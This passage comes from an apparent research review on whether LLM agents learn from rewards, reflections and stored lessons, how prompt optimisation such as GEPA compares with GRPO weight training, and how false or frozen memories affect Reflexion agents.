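In total, 213 pairs didn't improve, 133 improved regardless of the reward, and only 14 (3.9%) were reward-sensitive. The last count is weaker evidence against the reinforcement learning view than it looks, because the sorting rule counts a tie as improvement regardless of the reward. If the rewards made no difference and the scores never tied, true rewards would beat both false versions by luck at least a third of the time, which is about 49 of the 147 pairs that improved. The actual count of 14 is so far below this that ties must be common. Many of the ties are probably problems that the model solved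 every time with any memory, where a true reward had no room to help.

The split was also different when the memory could grow, with reward-sensitive problems making up half of those that improved on MBPP+. Luck could account for much of that half too, since this sorting again used average scores without significance tests. The experiments support the claim that attempts help without true rewards, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often rewards matter.

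### Copying past attempts

If the rewards do so little, the attempts themselves must be doing most of the work. Kwon and colleagues measured how much more likely Qwen-3.5-9B was to write a particular attempt $\tau$ again because it was in memory:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\})$$

Here $q$ is the problem with its instructions, $M$ is a memory of ten attempts, and $M \setminus \{\tau\}$ is the same memory without $\tau$. They averaged the log-probabilities per token. They also sampled 500 programs per condition, and the replay rate below is the share that matched $\tau$ in structure.

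| Memory | $\Delta$, worst attempt | $\Delta$, best attempt | Replay, worst | Replay, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Same, with the reward of $\tau$ flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Showing the worst attempt made the model more likely to write it again, by a factor of about 1.5 per token. True rewards reduced this effect for the worst attempt and increased it for the best one, and flipped rewards did the reverse. The model therefore responds to the rewards in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts, but only weakly. Adding a reward changed $\Delta$ by at most 0.058, which is 14% of the 0.416 from showing the attempt. The gap between true and flipped rewards on the worst attempt seems the more natural comparison. It is about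 twice as large, but still only 27% of the effect of showing the attempt.

Other changes had much larger effects. Moving the best attempt to the end of the memory raised its replay rate from 3.0% to 13.2% (14.9% in an appendix table), and adding five more copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. Telling the model not to imitate earlier failures left the rate at which it copied something from memory at about 30%. Even without the memory, 16.3% of its programs matched one of the attempts stored there.

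Gumaan found the same tendency in much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. After a failed tool call, the software around an agent usually adds the call and its error message to the context. Given four possible next calls, the models put a probability of 0.06 on the failing call before they tried it and 0.54 afterwards. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, since replacing that text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failure led to the most repetition, because the model was then back in the context that had produced the mistake. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones.

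This suggests that Reflexion may succeed partly because a reflection changes the context without giving the model a failed attempt to copy, which might help even if the diagnosis is wrong. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the raw attempts with written reflections, the copying disappeared. Only about 12% of programs matched a stored attempt, fewer than with no memory. With both reflections and attempts in the context, the rate was 18%, well below the 30% for attempts with scores. So reflections seem to steer the model away from its old answers in a way that scores don't, although these rates don't measure whether the new answers are better.

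Kwon and colleagues limit their claim to raw attempts with scores and leave open whether it extends to reflections. An additional experiment suggests that it might not. They replaced the numerical scores in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". Flipping these words lowered performance, whereas flipping the numbers had made no visible difference. They give no significance test, but the result would fit the idea that models respond more strongly to evaluations in words than to numbers.

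### The parallel with random labels

The classic form of in-context learning is a prompt with a few solved examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new case. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues reported that replacing the labels with random ones often made little difference. The examples helped mainly by showing the model the kind of text it would get and the form its answer should take. Kwon and colleagues argue that a reward next to a past attempt works like one of these labels, and that direct in-context reinforcement learning is a special case of in-context learning.

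To test the comparison, they damaged the attempts kept in memory. On the MBPP problems, a memory of real attempts gave an average score of 0.245. Shuffling the lines in the middle gave 0.243, splicing attempts together gave 0.251, and inserting a random token to break the syntax gave 0.242. Attempts at a different problem gave only 0.122. It seems that the model needs relevant code in its memory, but that the code doesn't have to run.

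They draw the same conclusion from ScienceWorld, but the results there don't support it. Real attempts from earlier rounds scored −42.2 (failures can carry large penalties), and attempts at a different task scored −43.0. If real attempts were no better than irrelevant ones, shuffling had no benefit to remove.

The parallel may also depend on model size. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge evidence that larger models do in-context learning differently, and they didn't test any very large ones.

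A process can be both in-context learning and reinforcement learning, since the networks trained by algorithm distillation do reinforcement learning in their context. The flipped rewards challenge the narrower claim that an agent improves because of its rewards. If it improves equally well with false rewards, it isn't doing reinforcement learning even under the textbook's broad definition. In Reflexion, however, the reward also determines when the agent stops, so flipping it would ruin the method no matter how little the model learned from it.

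### Why two groups found opposite results

Song and colleagues had reported that performance fell when they set all the rewards to zero. Their experiments differ from those of Kwon and colleagues in several ways:

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen-3.5-9B with a growing memory; six small to mid-sized models with a fixed one |
| Tasks | Game of 24, stories, ScienceWorld | Short Python problems, ScienceWorld |
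| Position of rewards | After individual steps, except in the stories | One per attempt |
| False rewards | All zeros | Flipped, random or missing |
| Attempts in the context | As many as fit | Ten chosen at random for coding; all for ScienceWorld |
| Main measure | Best score so far | Score of the current attempt |

The placement of rewards after individual actions seems the most likely explanation. In one of Song and colleagues' published ScienceWorld prompts, the task is to change the state of water. Going to the bathroom earns 3 points, focusing on the water in the toilet earns 66, and most later actions earn nothing. These rewards show which actions to keep. With only the total of 71, the model would have to work that out. Setting every number to zero therefore removes a lot of information.

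How much a score adds depends on the task. It adds little when a model can judge its answer by reading it, as it often can with a short Python function. But a model can't judge its guess at the abstract of a paper it has never seen, and Song and colleagues reported their most interesting gain on that task. Kwon and colleagues suggest that direct in-context reinforcement learning succeeds mostly where the model could already produce good answers, and the abstracts look like a counterexample. However, nobody seems to have repeated that task with flipped or random rewards. If the guesses improved just as much with those rewards, the gain must have come from something else.

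Differences in the models and measures could also explain part of the conflict. GPT-4.1 may make better use of rewards than a model with 9 billion weights. The best score so far can only go up, so a method with more varied attempts has an advantage on that measure even if its average attempt is no better. For now, the most reasonable reading is that models do use rewards, and that the benefit depends on how much information a reward adds to what they can infer from the attempt itself.

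### Prompt optimisation with wrong answers

Prompt optimisers can be tested in a similar way, by giving the critic false answers. Melcer and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three sets of difficult questions:

- **GPQA Diamond:** 198 expert-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. The false answer was the next option in the list.
- **Web of Lies:** puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, where the answer for a character can also be "unknown". The false answer was random.
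- **Multistep Arithmetic:** calculations with made-up operators. The experimenters added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer.

In each run, the optimiser worked through 30 training questions in batches of three. In some runs it used the chain of criticisms from the textual gradient methods, and in others it wrote a new prompt in one step. In the "naive" runs, each new prompt automatically replaced the old one. In the "validated" runs, the optimiser wrote three candidates per batch and accepted the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions. The chain and one-step versions each had 30 naive runs and 5 validated runs.

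Prompts developed with false answers did not do significantly worse on the test questions in any of the 12 comparisons. This would be bizarre in weight training, where a network trained on wrong answers learns to give them. Melcer and colleagues tested for this too by running the optimiser on the same false answers for 100 steps, but the resulting prompts still did not make the model reproduce them.

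But finding no significant harm doesn't rule out harm. The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. For a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), the power was 0.79 in the naive trials but only 0.12 in the validated ones, which had five trials per version. The validated comparisons therefore provide almost no evidence either way. The naive comparisons are decent evidence against a large effect, but could easily miss a moderate one. The validated comparisons are also more relevant, because validation is standard in the better optimisers.

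Melcer and colleagues think that optimisation mostly improves the format of answers and adds general instructions, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough not to be cut off. A critic can work out this advice from the model's attempts without knowing the right answers.

The results for missing answers complicate this a little. On Web of Lies, naive runs did significantly worse with no answers than with correct ones, while false answers did not detectably hurt performance. This may be because the model was too quick to answer "unknown", and even a random answer shows the critic that a puzzle usually has a definite solution.

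False feedback helped in one run. An optimised critic, which didn't see the correct answers, judged the model's solution to a puzzle in which one character's status was unknown. The critic wrongly claimed that all three characters were telling the truth. The resulting prompt told the model that these puzzles always have definite answers and that it should never accept "unknown" prematurely. The claim about definite answers is false, but this section of the prompt raised the score because "unknown" is rarely correct in this dataset. Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's sections separately and found that this one produced the improvement. Critics with access to the correct answers tended to give softer and more accurate advice, which the model often didn't follow.

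The feedback can still be useful. In the naive trials on both Web of Lies and Multistep Arithmetic, the textual gradient method beat a request to improve the prompt without seeing any attempts. As in the experiments with flipped rewards, seeing the attempts helped, even though it seemed to matter little whether the evaluation was true. True answers may matter more when the optimiser chooses between prompts. In one exploratory comparison, false validation answers lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic ($p = 0.024$).

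The result probably wouldn't hold for feedback that contains facts the model needs. In the simulated bank, where the agent had to follow rules it couldn't guess, a false list of actions would presumably have led it to make the wrong changes to the database.

### Falsifying the lessons themselves

The closest test of written lessons comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (a different group from the one behind ExpeL). They interfered with the memories of four existing systems, including ExpeL. For written lessons, they used four kinds of damage:

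- **Empty:** the introduction to the lesson remains, but the lesson is gone.
- **Corrupt:** the lesson has key parts changed at random, such as the actions it mentions.
- **Irrelevant:** a generic text unrelated to the task takes the lesson's place.
- **Filler:** strings of symbols such as "%$#&" take its place.

ExpeL gives its agent both lessons and complete past attempts. Removing the attempts, or replacing them with irrelevant ones, lowered success on most tasks, while damaging or removing the lessons usually changed very little. This held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

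The attempts might have made the lessons redundant, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web-browsing tasks, but replacing them with corrupt lessons, irrelevant text or even filler left success about the same.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that agents learn from the content of what they write down. It is also strange, because it's hard to see why a row of symbols should help an agent use a website. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simply having a block of text present may be enough to change the model's behaviour. They also found that many lessons were too vague to guide any decision, so they had little content to corrupt. In some question-answering tasks, where lessons and attempts had more similar effects, the model could often rely on what it already knew.

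Reflexion wasn't among the four systems. ReasoningBank's lessons have to apply to new tasks, while a Reflexion note can contain a fact about the task at hand, such as the location of a lamp. An agent that reads the wrong location should go to the wrong desk. Shinn and colleagues found an 8-point advantage for adding a reflection to the last attempt, but they didn't compare the reflection with a false or irrelevant one of the same length, so the result doesn't show whether the reflection's content mattered.

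Reflexion's logs offer only indirect evidence that content matters. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports that agents corrected themselves almost ten times as often on HumanEval, where a failed test identifies the exact error, as on HotpotQA, where they learn only whether the answer was right. But programming and trivia questions differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

### The experiment that would decide

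No published experiment seems to have replaced Reflexion's notes with false ones while keeping everything else the same. *SRPO* (2026) includes most of the necessary controls: reflections from other problems, reflections with their words shuffled, a fixed template, and a bare statement of whether the last attempt was correct. But it uses reflections in training, so its results can't show what a frozen model does with a note. Researchers could use the same controls without training.

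They would start with a set of failed attempts at tasks that can be reset, and have a model write one note about each. The agent would then retry every task many times, with a different text in its context each time and nothing else changed. The possible explanations predict different results, compared with a retry that has no added text:

| Added text | If any new text helps | If relevant text helps, true or false | If true content helps |
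|---|---|---|---|
| "The last attempt failed" | Better | No change | No change |
| A note about another task | Better | No change | No change |
| A note about this task with a false detail | Better | Better | Worse |
| The original note, if it is correct | Better | Better | Better |

The false notes should have the same length and style as the originals, and the experimenters should falsify facts and explanations separately. In the task with the mug and the desk lamp, the note gave the right location but a doubtful explanation of the mistake. Changing "desk 1" to "desk 2" would test whether the agent uses the fact, and changing only the explanation would test whether it needs to understand its failure. It's quite possible that only the fact matters, in which case the agent would be learning from its notes, but mostly by using them as a list of things it has seen.

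The measure should be success on the next attempt, so that extra retries can't inflate it. The whole experiment should run with and without the failed attempt in the context, because the model may copy that attempt regardless of the note's content. The experiment would also need to be much larger than the original experiments. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 48% with a power of 0.8 takes about 600 independent attempts per condition, compared with the 100 questions in the Reflexion experiment.

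## Whether stored text can do the work of weight training

Agrawal and colleagues made the boldest claim about how stored text compares with weight training when they introduced GEPA, the method that evolves a set of prompts. They reported that it beat GRPO, which trains the weights, by 6% on average and by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

### GEPA against GRPO on six tasks

The comparison used Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, for both methods. GRPO got 24,000 rollouts per task, from 500 steps with four examples per step and 12 attempts per example. It used LoRA, which saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones.

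| Task | What the system has to do | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions from several Wikipedia articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Obey exact constraints on the form of an answer | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | Find the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Get help from an untrusted model without leaking personal data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
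| AIME 2025 | Solve competition maths problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solve mixed maths problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

The percentages in the headline are percentage points. GEPA won on five tasks, but HotpotQA and HoVer account for more than nine tenths of the net gain. Both are search tasks in which the feedback listed the documents the system had missed. GEPA and GRPO were practically tied on LiveBench-Math, and GRPO won by 6 points on AIME.

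The figure of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That count leaves out the rest of the run, which continued to 3,593 rollouts and was needed to show that no later prompt was better. GRPO's count covers its whole run, although its best checkpoint was also kept and may have come much sooner. GRPO also ended below the untrained model on this task, so there was no improvement for GEPA to match. Over complete runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts, which is still a large reduction. It matched GRPO's best validation score after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task.

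### What the comparison controls for

Both methods used the same data, systems and scoring. With GEPA, Qwen3 8B wrote its own prompts without help from a stronger model. That counts in GEPA's favour, since later studies often use a much larger model to write the prompts.

However, GRPO learned from a numerical score, while GEPA's reflecting model could read which documents were missing or which constraints the answer had broken. The experiment therefore changes both the type of feedback and whether the lesson is stored in text or in weights.

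Rollout counts are also an imperfect measure of the resources each method uses. They leave out GRPO's gradient computations and GEPA's reflection calls, and GEPA's rollouts get longer as its prompts grow. Optimising prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini on all six tasks cost $86, but Agrawal and colleagues give no comparable figure for GRPO.

The researchers tuned GRPO by hand, trying several learning rates and other settings. They also trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA probably doesn't explain it. The length of training is a bigger concern.

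Agrawal and colleagues cite GRPO projects that used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so 24,000 is a short run. HotpotQA also had only 150 training questions, and each came up about 13 times. The published settings include accumulating gradients over 20 steps before each update. If those are the same steps as the 500, the weights changed only 25 times. The one-point gain on HotpotQA therefore seems to reflect training that had barely started rather than the limit of what weight training can do.

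### What longer weight training achieved

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained the same model's weights for longer, using an algorithm related to GRPO. Two of them had also worked on GEPA, one as its first author, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. On HoVer-hard, a set of difficult fact-checking problems, the untrained model scored 2.6%, a GEPA prompt raised this to 10.1%, and weight training reached 19.7%. On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, the corresponding scores were 22.8%, 30.2% and 41.4%.

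By that point in the CodeIO run, weight training had used about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO used in the GEPA experiments. The tasks and budgets differ, so these results don't contradict the earlier ones. Stored text may well work better than weight training after a few thousand rollouts but worse after a few hundred thousand.

*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that whether optimising the harness can match weight training depends on the task. The harness is everything around the model, including its prompts and the code that formats tool results and decides when to stop. On search questions with Qwen3.5-2B, optimising the harness matched the best result of weight training with 5.79% as many rollouts. On competition maths, it reached 0.42%, while weight training reached 15.42%. Weight training also did clearly better on chess puzzles with a 4-billion-weight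 model.

Much of the improvement in search came from code that processed the model's queries and controlled how many documents were returned, so stored lessons don't fully explain it. The code raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document with the answer from 27% to 61%.

GEPA has helped less in other studies. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA searched for a prompt that would make Qwen3 8B endorse people's actions in the same cases as human respondents did. After about 8,000 evaluations, it hadn't found one better than the original. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) used GEPA on a prompt for choosing between expert programs, and accuracy changed by +2.5, +1.5, +3.4 and −0.4 points in four settings.

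### A limit of the model or of the search

In the notation for expected return, the limit on what text can elicit from a frozen model is the first term below, where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $c_0$ for the original prompt:

$$\max_{c} J(\theta_0, c) \le \max_{\theta,\, c} J(\theta, c) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\theta} J(\theta, c_0) \le \max_{\theta,\, c} J(\theta, c)$$

The best combination of weights and text is at least as good as the best result from changing either alone, but the formulas don't rank text against weights. Experiments show only the best result that a particular search found, not these maxima. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this distinction between the behaviours a method can express and how efficiently its optimiser finds them. It also cites work by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search was competitive, with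 GRPO ahead on some tasks.

The maths result from Kim and colleagues looks like a real limit of the model. At first, about 96% of its responses hit the 8,192-token limit. The harness search tried capping the response, limiting the number of turns and adding a step to recover a final answer. After 46,080 rollouts, the share of responses with an answer in the required form had risen from 0% to 0.63%. Weight training cut the share that hit the token limit to 31%. After a small weight update, a harness search of just 4,608 rollouts raised the share with a usable answer from 0.83% to 4.38%. These gains are tiny, but they suggest that the model had to become able to follow the new instructions before they could help.

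In other cases, the search for a prompt seems to be at fault. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA barely improved two small Qwen models on reasoning benchmarks. Another optimiser made clear gains with the same frozen models by using reinforcement learning on a few well-chosen training problems to find a prompt, so better prompts existed than the ones GEPA found. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) gives control of the search to an agent, which beat GEPA on every prompt task tested while making the same number of calls to the model being improved.

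The sycophancy result is also weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. The validation set had 1,000 examples, so after scoring the original prompt, a budget of 8,000 allowed at most seven more full validations.

All the direct comparisons here use small models, with 2 to 8 billion weights. GEPA's average gain was larger on GPT-4.1 Mini (12.2 points) than on Qwen3 8B (9.6), and stored text can presumably do more as models get better at following long instructions.

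### Data and running costs

Stored text needs less data than weight training. Kim and colleagues used 256 examples per domain for harness search and about 16,000 to 19,000 for weight training. Text can also help when every attempt fails. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with a puzzle about finding a path through a network, which the untrained model almost never solved. With ordinary weight training, rewards stayed near zero for about 250 steps. When GEPA also rewrote the prompts, using feedback on where each path went wrong, rewards began to rise around step 50.

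The saving has a price later, because the model has to read the longer prompt every time. Suppose optimisation adds 1,000 tokens to a prompt, and input costs $0.50 per million tokens (an invented but plausible price). A million calls then involve a billion extra tokens, which cost $500. If weight training costs $C$ dollars more than prompt optimisation, the number of calls at which the two cost the same is

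$$n = \frac{C}{\text{extra tokens} \times \text{price per token}}$$

With $C$ at $5,000, that is 10 million calls. A system that makes four model calls per task, each with 1,000 extra tokens, reaches that total after 2.5 million tasks. Discounts for repeated text raise both numbers.

A longer prompt can also offset its cost by shortening the answers. In the run described in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, the new maths prompt called for only the final answer, and the average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, those 377 tokens cost as much as 1,885 input tokens, more than the 1,000 in the example above. The average response time also fell, from 66 to 46 seconds. Weight training can shorten answers too, as it did in the maths experiment by Kim and colleagues.

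### Transfer to new tasks and other models

IFBench is a reasonable test of transfer because its test constraints don't appear in the training data. Qwen3 8B's score changed little with either GEPA or GRPO, rising 1.7 points with GEPA and falling 1.0 with GRPO, but it fell 8.7 points with the version of GEPA that merges prompts. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 4.9 points.

Results are more encouraging for *AdaGEPA*, a variant of GEPA that chooses its feedback examples adaptively. With half the rollouts, its prompts for tracking what a customer wants beat GEPA's by 7.7 points on new dialogues about familiar services and by 5.2 points on services it hadn't seen. A better prompt can therefore keep some of its advantage on related tasks, but this doesn't show that a prompt written for one kind of task helps with a very different one.

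Text has a clear advantage when the model changes. A LoRA add-on fits only the model it was trained for, but anyone can paste a prompt into another model. When Agrawal and colleagues moved prompts from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, scores rose on all six tasks. Half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, which rose by 27.7 points, while the two maths tasks rose by only 3.3 and 1.1. On HoVer, the transferred prompts beat those optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini (54.7 against 51.7). Instructions about how a search system works are presumably useful to any model that uses it, whereas general advice on maths adds little for a model already better at maths.

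### How much a prompt can hold

With a vocabulary of 150,000, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so a 1,000-token prompt can hold up to roughly two kilobytes. Even a small LoRA adapter has millions of trainable parameters. This difference in capacity matters less than it seems, because a short instruction can draw on much of what the model already knows, but text is still a poor place to store thousands of unrelated lessons.

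*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) followed a prompt through two rounds of optimisation on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly through named lessons about individual tasks. It appeared to hardcode some details from the first set of tasks, and it transferred badly to later ones. The poor transfer may have more to do with how specific the lessons were than with how many there were. Finding the storage limit would require an experiment that adds useful lessons while keeping their quality constant.

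### Training text and weights together

Tiwari and colleagues combined the two in a method called Fast-Slow Training, in which text is the part that changes quickly:

1. GEPA rewrites the prompts for the current version of the model and keeps the best four or eight.
2. The model attempts each training problem several times, with the attempts divided evenly among the prompts.
3. The algorithm compares the rewards of all attempts at a problem, whichever prompt they used, and updates the weights.
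4. After six weight updates, GEPA runs again, starting from the existing prompts.

This matched the best score of ordinary weight training in a third of the steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard. GEPA needs its own rollouts, which reduced the total saving to 51% on those two tasks and 16% on maths. The final scores were also higher, at 43.7% against 41.4% on CodeIO and 22.9% against 19.7% on HoVer-hard. The weights moved less from their original values, and the model learned a second task better afterwards.

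Tiwari and colleagues also mixed and matched weights and prompts on 221 HoVer-hard problems:

| Weights | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | From joint training | 10.6% |
| From joint training | Original | 11.6% |
| From ordinary weight training | Original | 16.4% |
| From joint training | Optimised for the original model | 17.9% |
| From ordinary weight training | Optimised afterwards | 19.3% |
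| From joint training | From joint training | 21.2% |

The jointly trained weights depend heavily on their prompt, and without it they do worse than weights from ordinary training. The last two rows, 19.3% and 21.2%, are only about four problems apart, so optimising the prompt after weight training may be nearly as good as the more complicated method. Optimising the prompt before weight training gave about the same final scores as no prompt optimisation, apparently because the weights had learned whatever the prompt contained.

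On maths, almost all of the improvement came from training the weights. The method's details also matter a lot. With GEPA's original settings, joint training on CodeIO scored 39.9% after 500 steps, compared with 39.7% for weight training alone.

Kim and colleagues got larger gains from alternating short phases of weight training and harness search than from one long phase of weight training followed by one long harness search. The scores were 48.3% and 43.0% on search questions, and 24.8% and 15.6% on maths. They attribute the difference to over-optimisation, in which a long phase fits the weights to a harness that is about to change. However, they report the best test score from any point in each run, which inflates all the results. When they restricted the harness search to prompts, the combination did worse on search questions than either method alone.

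Text can also be a step toward weight training. Through distillation, a model can learn to give the same answers without a prompt that it gave with one, which would remove the need to process a long prompt on every call. Tiwari and colleagues tried a simple version, but its performance levelled off below that of joint training. *RLPE* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train one model to write prompts for another.

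### Which conditions favour text, weights or both

The evidence favours text when there are at most a few hundred examples, when attempts are expensive, or when the feedback contains facts about the task that the model can use immediately. Text is also the only option when the user can't train the model's weights. Weight training does better when the model can't yet carry out good instructions, and when there are thousands of examples and enough money for a long run. It is also the better choice when the model will be called a very large number of times afterwards, because the cost of a long prompt adds up.

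For anyone who can both train the weights and search for a better harness, Kim and colleagues suggest trying a short search before any extensive training. If the search helps, the weights may not need to change. If it doesn't, a small weight update followed by another search is worth trying before giving up on text, based on their results with maths problems. Joint training makes most sense when the highest possible score matters and the weights and prompt will stay together, because replacing either one later can lose much of the gain.

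## False, outdated and lost lessons

The comparisons between text and weights measure how much each one helps on average, but stored text can also leave an agent worse off than an empty memory would. A note can be false from the start or go out of date, and the agent can lose a good note when it rewrites its memory.

### How a false note reinforces itself

Suppose the agent in the median task learns only that its attempt failed. The code mishandles even-length lists, but the agent writes a note saying that the function doesn't sort the list properly. It then rewrites the sorting code, and the tests fail again. When the model writes the next note, its context contains the old note and a failed attempt that was mostly about sorting, so it naturally blames sorting again. After three attempts, the memory holds three notes that agree only because the model based each new one on the last.

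Du describes another route to the same result. An agent that concludes a call to an outside service always fails will stop making it, and so never gets the evidence that would overturn the conclusion. Suppose the call actually works 80% of the time. An agent that gives up after one failure has a 20% chance of abandoning this useful option on the first try. If it waits for three failures in a row, the chance that it gives up after the first three tries is only 0.8% ($0.2^3$). A safeguard that Du calls reflection grounding also demands more evidence, by requiring the agent to cite specific past episodes for each lesson. Those episodes may be unrepresentative, but a person can check them.

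### Repeated notes in the Reflexion logs

*Honest Lying* calls this failure memory confabulation: the agent stores a false account of its task or its mistake and acts on it in later attempts. Its evidence comes mainly from public logs of old Reflexion runs. To find memories that had stopped changing, it uses a measure called the Reflection Repetition Rate:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\big|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists\, j < i,\ \text{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}\big|}{|M| - 1}$$

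Here $M$ is the list of all notes on one task, $r_0$ is the first note, and $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two notes are as strings of characters, from 0 to 1. The rate is the fraction of notes after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes five notes and three of the last four are near-copies, the rate is 0.75. A memory counts as frozen if the rate is at least 0.5.

In the ALFWorld logs, the agent needed at least one note on 50 tasks. The memory was frozen in 16 of them (32%). Those 16 took 7.6 trials on average, compared with 1.5 for the others.

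None of the 121 notes on the 16 tasks mentioned the object the agent was supposed to handle. In the most extreme case, the task was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, and all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent received the correct task description at the start of every attempt, but reportedly pursued the tomato task 14 times in a row.

### How far these numbers can be trusted

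The strong correlation (0.81) between repetition and slow progress is less informative than it looks, because it is partly built into the measure. An agent writes a note after each failure, so one that fails ten times has nine chances to repeat an earlier note, while one that succeeds after its first note has none.

The results table is also inconsistent. It lists the original agent as solving all 16 tasks in 2 to 14 trials each, and these counts add up to 121, the number of notes. Yet it gives the total as 0 out of 16, supposedly because the agent solved no task within ten trials, but 12 of the counts are below ten. If the individual counts are right, the agent eventually solved every task despite notes about the wrong object. Perhaps it could ignore its notes, or perhaps the analysis matched some notes to the wrong tasks, which would also explain why the share of correct notes was zero.

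To test whether the notes caused the failures, the researchers reran the 16 tasks and wiped the memory before each attempt. Only two tasks became easier, taking one trial instead of seven or eight. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten trials even without its memory, so they were apparently too hard for the model with or without false notes. Even the two easier tasks are weak evidence that the notes did harm. If "one trial" means the first attempt, memory can't explain the difference, because a Reflexion agent's memory is also empty at that point. If the count starts from zero, "one trial" means the second attempt, and the notes could have mattered.

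The weakest part of *Honest Lying* is its comparison between benchmarks. The share of frozen cases was 82% on WebShop, 46% on HotpotQA and 17% on HumanEval, and the paper concludes that specific feedback, such as HumanEval's failed tests, prevents confabulation. But "frozen" is measured differently on HotpotQA, where it means that the agent never answered the question correctly in seven trials. The paper also claims that agents corrected themselves almost ten times as often on HumanEval as on HotpotQA. This seems to come from dividing HumanEval's repetition rate, 0.59, by the HotpotQA figure in the same table, 0.059, which is the rate at which the agent corrected wrong answers. That comparison is meaningless, although the idea that specific feedback prevents confabulation is plausible.

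Finally, the logs come from GPT-3.5, which is years out of date. When the researchers repeated the 16 tasks with GPT-4o mini, all 142 notes mentioned the right object, but the model still solved only two tasks and had a repetition rate of 0.53. It also made new mistakes, such as copying the numbered plans in its notes into the command line, where they did nothing.

### Notes based on the failed steps

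If a model misdiagnoses its failures, a program can supply the facts. *Honest Lying* uses a program to search the record of each failed attempt for commands that got the response "Nothing happens" and commands that the agent kept repeating. The program adds these and the task description to the prompt for the next note. The model then has to explain those failures and plan around them, without inventing its own interpretation.

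With this repair, 134 of 156 notes (86%) mentioned the right object, and the repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, including the two it could solve without memory. On the third, which involved a mug and a desk lamp, the agent had kept following directions for a different room until the extracted failures led it to look for another lamp.

The new prompt also makes the higher share of correct notes a little too easy to achieve, because it puts the task on its own line and requires exact object names. A model could mention the mug without identifying its mistake, so its note could be accurate but not useful.

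The repair may have done nothing on programming. When the researchers tried it on four HumanEval problems with frozen memories, the number solved stayed at two. Repetition rose on two of the problems, from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The reported average still fell from 0.59 to 0.44 because the agent solved the other two problems on its first attempt this time, so it wrote no notes for them and they counted as zero.

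### Self-correction without outside evidence

Researchers had found related weaknesses before anyone studied frozen memories. In intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews and revises its own answer with no new information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared this with revision in which the correct answer determined when to stop:

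| Model and questions | First answer | Stops when correct | Two rounds, no outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the outside check, a revision could never spoil a correct answer, because the loop stopped once the answer was correct. Reflexion's experiments on HotpotQA had the same advantage. Without the check, GPT-3.5 did far worse on the common-sense questions, which are multiple-choice with plausible wrong options. Huang and colleagues think the request for a review pushed the model to pick a different option.

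"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" found that part of Self-Refine's reported gain came from a poor first prompt. On a writing task with required words, the feedback prompt explained the requirements better than the first prompt did. With the full requirements in the first prompt, the initial answers scored 81.8, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1.

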